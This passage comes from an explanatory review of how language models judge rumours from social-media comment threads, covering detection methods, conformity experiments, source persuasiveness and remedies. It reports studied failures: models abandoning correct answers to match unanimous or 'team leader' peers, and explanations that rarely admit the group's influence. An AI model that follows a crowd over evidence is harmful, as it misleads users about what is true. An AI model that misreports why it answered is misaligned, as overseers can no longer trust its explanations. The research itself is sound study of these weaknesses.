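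The full method, LeRuD, also tells the model to consider writing style and common sense. It supplies the comments in batches of 100, oldest first, because accuracy fell sharply when the model received too many at once. LeRuD was 94.0% accurate on Twitter and 98.1% on Weibo, compared with 88.8% and 92.6% for Bi-GCN, which needed labelled training data. Without the instruction about rebuttals, the model caught slightly more fake stories but also labelled many more real ones as fake. On Weibo, the share of its "fake" verdicts that were correct fell from 97.3% to 87.8%.

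The instruction treats a lack of objections as evidence for the story. That is risky for new rumours, because people in the PHEME threads tended to support false rumours until someone had resolved them. The test probably made the instruction look safer than it is, because it compared false rumours with non-rumours and left out true rumours, which also attract doubt. The test threads were also long, averaging 232 comments on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, so some may have contained late refutations. However, LeRuD also beat the other detectors at every early deadline in the study, so late refutations cannot explain all of its advantage.

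The researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly about the stories and removed those for which its answers showed prior knowledge, 18.8% of the Twitter stories and 4.3% of the Weibo ones. This was a sensible precaution, but information missing from a model's answer to one question may still affect its answer to another.

*Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts from GPT-3.5 and four small open models on the same collections, with and without comments. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt and of Bi-GCN after training on each collection.

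| Collection | Post only | Post and comments | Post, comments and reply links | Bi-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 52.2% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 82.3% |
| Twitter, COVID-19 | 41.3% | 47.6% | 56.4% | 77.5% |
| CED (Weibo) | 48.3% | 65.4% | 57.4% | 93.5% |
| Weibo, COVID-19 | 43.4% | 37.2% | 48.1% | 91.6% |
| PHEME5 | 54.8% | 46.3% | 66.3% | 81.5% |

Adding comments raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on three collections and lowered it on two. Across all five models, comments raised accuracy in 18 of 25 comparisons, so the threads evidently contained useful information. But most scores were still far below Bi-GCN's, and some were no better than guessing. Telling the models who had replied to whom helped in some cases and hurt in others.

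Part of the problem was the length of the threads, which averaged about 79,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Twitter pandemic collection, while one of the models could process only 4,096. Training did not reliably help a model use comments either. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labelled examples, it was less accurate with comments than without them on four of the five collections.

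These models are now obsolete, and current ones can process much longer threads. Published tests on threads still use older models. The 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which an agent decides when to stop collecting posts, used three language models from 2024. On all four datasets, all three models scored higher at the agent's stopping point than with the first post alone, but the gains in macro F1 ranged from 0.008 to 0.167. The agent had also learned to avoid points where later posts misled the model, so these gains do not show that a complete thread would help. With Mistral, one of the three models, the agent used only 4% of the posts in the TWITTER dataset, and macro F1 still rose by 0.087.

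### Giving both sides a hearing

*Breaking Event Rumor Detection via Stance-Separated Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes S2MAD, a system for detecting rumours about the pandemic. It presents replies that support a claim separately from those that oppose it, so that nine supporting replies, for example, do not dominate a single opposing one.

A language model first scores each comment from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and gives 0 to comments that conflict with common sense. One agent receives the most supportive comments and another receives the most opposed. Each gives a verdict, reads the other's argument and responds. If they still disagree after two rounds, a third agent decides. The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5.

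| Method | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a simple prompt | 64.3% | 76.2% |
| Debate, comments divided at random | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| Debate, comments divided by stance | 76.5% | 81.0% |

Debate helped little or not at all when the program divided the comments at random, so dividing them by stance seems to matter. Dividing by stance could help in the Eastfield thread, where one agent would receive the link to the council's record and the other would receive nine versions of the same rumour.

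The scoring could also discard the best evidence. It ranks comments by how strongly they oppose the claim, so in a long thread a furious "This is a lie!" may displace a calm comment with a link. A surprising but accurate reply may receive a 0 for conflicting with common sense. For posts that only express an opinion, the prompt has the model assess whether they could damage trust in the government or public figures, which has no bearing on whether the posts are true.

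The method also needs commenters who disagree. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, studied election rumours among nearly 15 million posts on Truth Social, a platform popular with Donald Trump's supporters. Conversations there only occasionally developed into deep threads with mixed views, and the researchers decided against methods that rely on opposing replies. On such a platform, the opposing agent in a debate might have no comments to use.

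### Whether models follow a majority

A model that judges claims more accurately when it sees comments may be using the facts in them or following the majority opinion. Experiments on conformity test this more directly. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked 11 models multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six other participants had all given the same wrong answer. GPT-4o changed 24.4% of the answers it had got right alone, compared with 10.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 95.3% for the small Qwen2-7B.

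The group's past answers also mattered. In one version, the six participants answered several earlier questions wrongly and then answered the current one correctly. Llama 3 70B abandoned 69.9% of its right answers, apparently because the earlier errors led it to reject the group's answer. A model judging a comment thread could likewise reject a genuine document because the user who linked to it had a record of posting hoaxes.

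Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 answers in which they had followed the group. Llama 3 70B cited the group's influence in 160 of 254 explanations, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it relied on the majority.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested whether groups correct models as easily as they mislead them. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, then saw short answers, without reasons, from six simulated peers and answered again. In the "split" condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

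| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

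Models switched from right to wrong answers 47 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong, but switched from wrong to right only 19 points more often when their peers were unanimously right. The gap may be partly because the questions a model first got wrong were harder. The models also differed widely. Qwen adopted almost any unanimous answer, whereas Gemma rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong.

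Following six people who agree can be sensible if they are competent and independent, but the models had no way of knowing whether their peers met either condition. A model has the same difficulty in a comment thread, where a few people can easily create the appearance of agreement.

### The missing experiment

Qu and colleagues kept each question fixed and changed only the peers' answers, which is close to the test that matters most here. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on news claims that separately varies how many replies support a claim and whether any reply contains evidence. Nan and colleagues gave language models the same stories with no comments, real comments and generated comments, and Tong and colleagues added hostile comments to stories. But the comments in both of these studies differed in content and tone as well as in the side they took.

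The results on quiz questions may understate how much a crowd sways a model's judgement of news, because a model can solve a logic puzzle by itself but cannot work out whether a pool passed an inspection this morning. The results may also overstate the crowd's influence, because real replies often contain reasons, and Weng and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more independent than small ones.

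Researchers could run the missing test by altering the Eastfield thread. They could keep the post fixed and cut the nine supporting replies to one, turn all nine into unsupported denials, or remove the link to the council's record. A model that relied on the record should reject the claim in the first two versions and become much less certain in the third. A model that counted the replies on each side would change its verdict when the nine became denials, but removing the link would hardly affect it.

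### Which sources models find convincing

A document in a thread helps only if the model gives it enough weight. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave.

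Relevance to the question mattered most. A passage won much more often if the researchers just added a line at the top saying it was about the question. Scientific references and a more confident style made little difference or even made a passage win less often. The models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little connection with how often it won.

These were models from 2023, and the passages did not come from comment threads, but the same tendency could mislead a model in the Eastfield case. Nine replies that repeat "failed its safety inspection" match the question almost word for word, while the council's record might be a table headed "Leisure facilities: quarterly compliance". A model could treat the replies as more relevant for that reason alone.

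Claims of authority, which anyone in a comment thread can make, also influence language models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to the judgements of human experts than to those of other models. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when their peers were split, and 20.6% when one of those peers had a title such as "team leader". As more peers had such titles, the models became more likely to choose the answer those peers endorsed, whether or not it was right.

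A program can instead make the model assess each piece of evidence separately. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, developed a method for posts on X that had received conflicting Community Notes. A language model identifies which side each note supports and scores the note from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether its names, dates and numbers match, how reliable its source is, and how much factual content it has. A note that merely repeats a rumour should score low on factual content. The program averages the four scores to get the note's quality, q, and adds up the notes on each side:

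strength of a side = Σ q

This reduces the influence of poor evidence, but enough poor notes can still outweigh better evidence. If the nine Eastfield replies each had a quality of 0.2, their total of 1.8 would exceed the council record's maximum possible score of 1. CoVer later discards weak evidence and checks whether the rest supports the claim, so it might still reject the rumour.

CoVer classified 86.0% of the posts correctly, but always answering "refuted" would be correct for about 81% of the posts in the full collection. CoVer's average accuracy over the two classes was 64.5%, compared with 50% for a program that always gave the same answer. The labels depend on how users rated the notes, and CoVer can take such ratings as input, which may have inflated its accuracy. The labels seem sound, since the majority view of three human annotators matched them for 94.2% of a sample of 500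 posts.

### Assistants on social media and in search

Many people now ask for these verdicts in public. On X, a user can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok's answer appears in the thread as another reply. Users may repeat it, and a detector that later processes the thread could count the answer and its copies as separate opinions. If someone asks Grok again further down the thread, its input may include its earlier answer.

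Models also have limited ability to judge claims without help. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) compiled 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked five models for verdicts, without any comment threads. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The smallest Llama 3.1 model declined 10.4% and was 62.7% accurate. All the models misjudged claims phrased as facts more often than claims phrased as opinions. Newer models and assistants with web search may do much better. But when a model has no knowledge of an event and finds nothing about it elsewhere, the replies may be the only information it has besides the claim itself.

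In a well-known failure in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which places a generated answer above the search results, recommended adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice apparently came from a single joke comment posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier, so the error did not require most commenters to be wrong. The system treated the joke as fact, perhaps partly because it answered the question so directly.

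A reply's tone is weak evidence of whether a claim is true, but it can show whether the writer meant the reply seriously. A model can therefore use tone to avoid treating jokes as testimony.

### When the thread has the first correction

The strongest reason for a model to use comments despite these failures is that a reply may contain the first correction of a false story or the first confirmation of a true one. A model that accepted only official sources would have rejected the true tsunami reports after the Chilean earthquake when they mattered most.

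Debunking a false rumour or publishing a Community Note also often takes many hours, whereas a witness can reply within minutes.

In the Eastfield thread, the official website could easily have been wrong. Suppose the council's record is a month old, and one parent posts a photograph of a closure notice that staff have just put on the door. A model would have to compare the dates and content of both sources to notice that the parent is right. The number of people who agreed with the parent would still not matter much, unless some of them had also been to the pool.

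### Remedies

A program can remove likes, shares and other totals before it gives a thread to a model. This is easy and loses little, since early votes can attract further votes whatever the quality of a comment. But the thread still shows that nine replies take the same side. To hide the size of the majority too, the program could supply one or two replies from each side, as S2MAD does on a larger scale. It would have to choose replies for the evidence they contain, because a random choice from the ten Eastfield replies would usually miss the link.

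**Merging duplicates** deals with repetition more directly. If the program replaced the nine replies with a note that several users cite the same screenshot, the model would receive one weak piece of evidence against one strong one. Paraphrases are harder to merge than identical text, and the program has to distinguish nine people who repeat a rumour from nine who each saw a closed door. Merging the witnesses' replies would discard real evidence. The benefit may also vary between models, since *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repetition in simulated social media depend on the model.

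A stricter approach is to **require outside sources**. One model lists the checkable statements in the replies, a search program looks for independent evidence about each, and a second model judges the claim from that evidence. The second model does not see the thread, so the nine angry replies cannot outweigh the evidence. The program must open the sources itself, because a model may give a persuasive description of a page as much weight as the page. It must also check where each source got its information, since a local news site may have copied the rumour from the same thread.

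This approach would fail for the parent with the photograph if the program dismissed every claim it could not find elsewhere. It would be better to report such a claim as unconfirmed and pass the photograph to a person. That would delay the verdict, but calling the claim false without evidence could suppress an accurate warning.

Asking the model to reason step by step or reflect on its answer is a less dependable remedy. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking models to reflect made them less likely to change any answer, including a wrong one. In tests by Weng and colleagues, reflection reduced how often Llama 3 70B followed a previously reliable group into an error from 44.4% to 22.8%, but increased the rate for Qwen2-72B from 30.5% to 45.0%.

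Comparing a model's verdicts with and without the thread can show where to look for a mistake, though it doesn't correct one. If the model answers "can't tell" from the post alone but "true" after reading the replies, the program can remove replies one at a time, or in groups that share a source, to find which ones changed the verdict. This is more reliable than asking the model to explain its verdict, since Qwen2-72B's explanations rarely mentioned the group's influence.

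The comparison needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers even when the replies give them no good reason to. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure. A program should therefore also test the post with replies that contain no information about the claim, and repeat each version several times. This takes many more model runs, so a platform might reserve it for posts that are spreading quickly. For the Eastfield post, a moderator would learn whether the verdict depended on the council's record or on the nine people who had seen the same screenshot.
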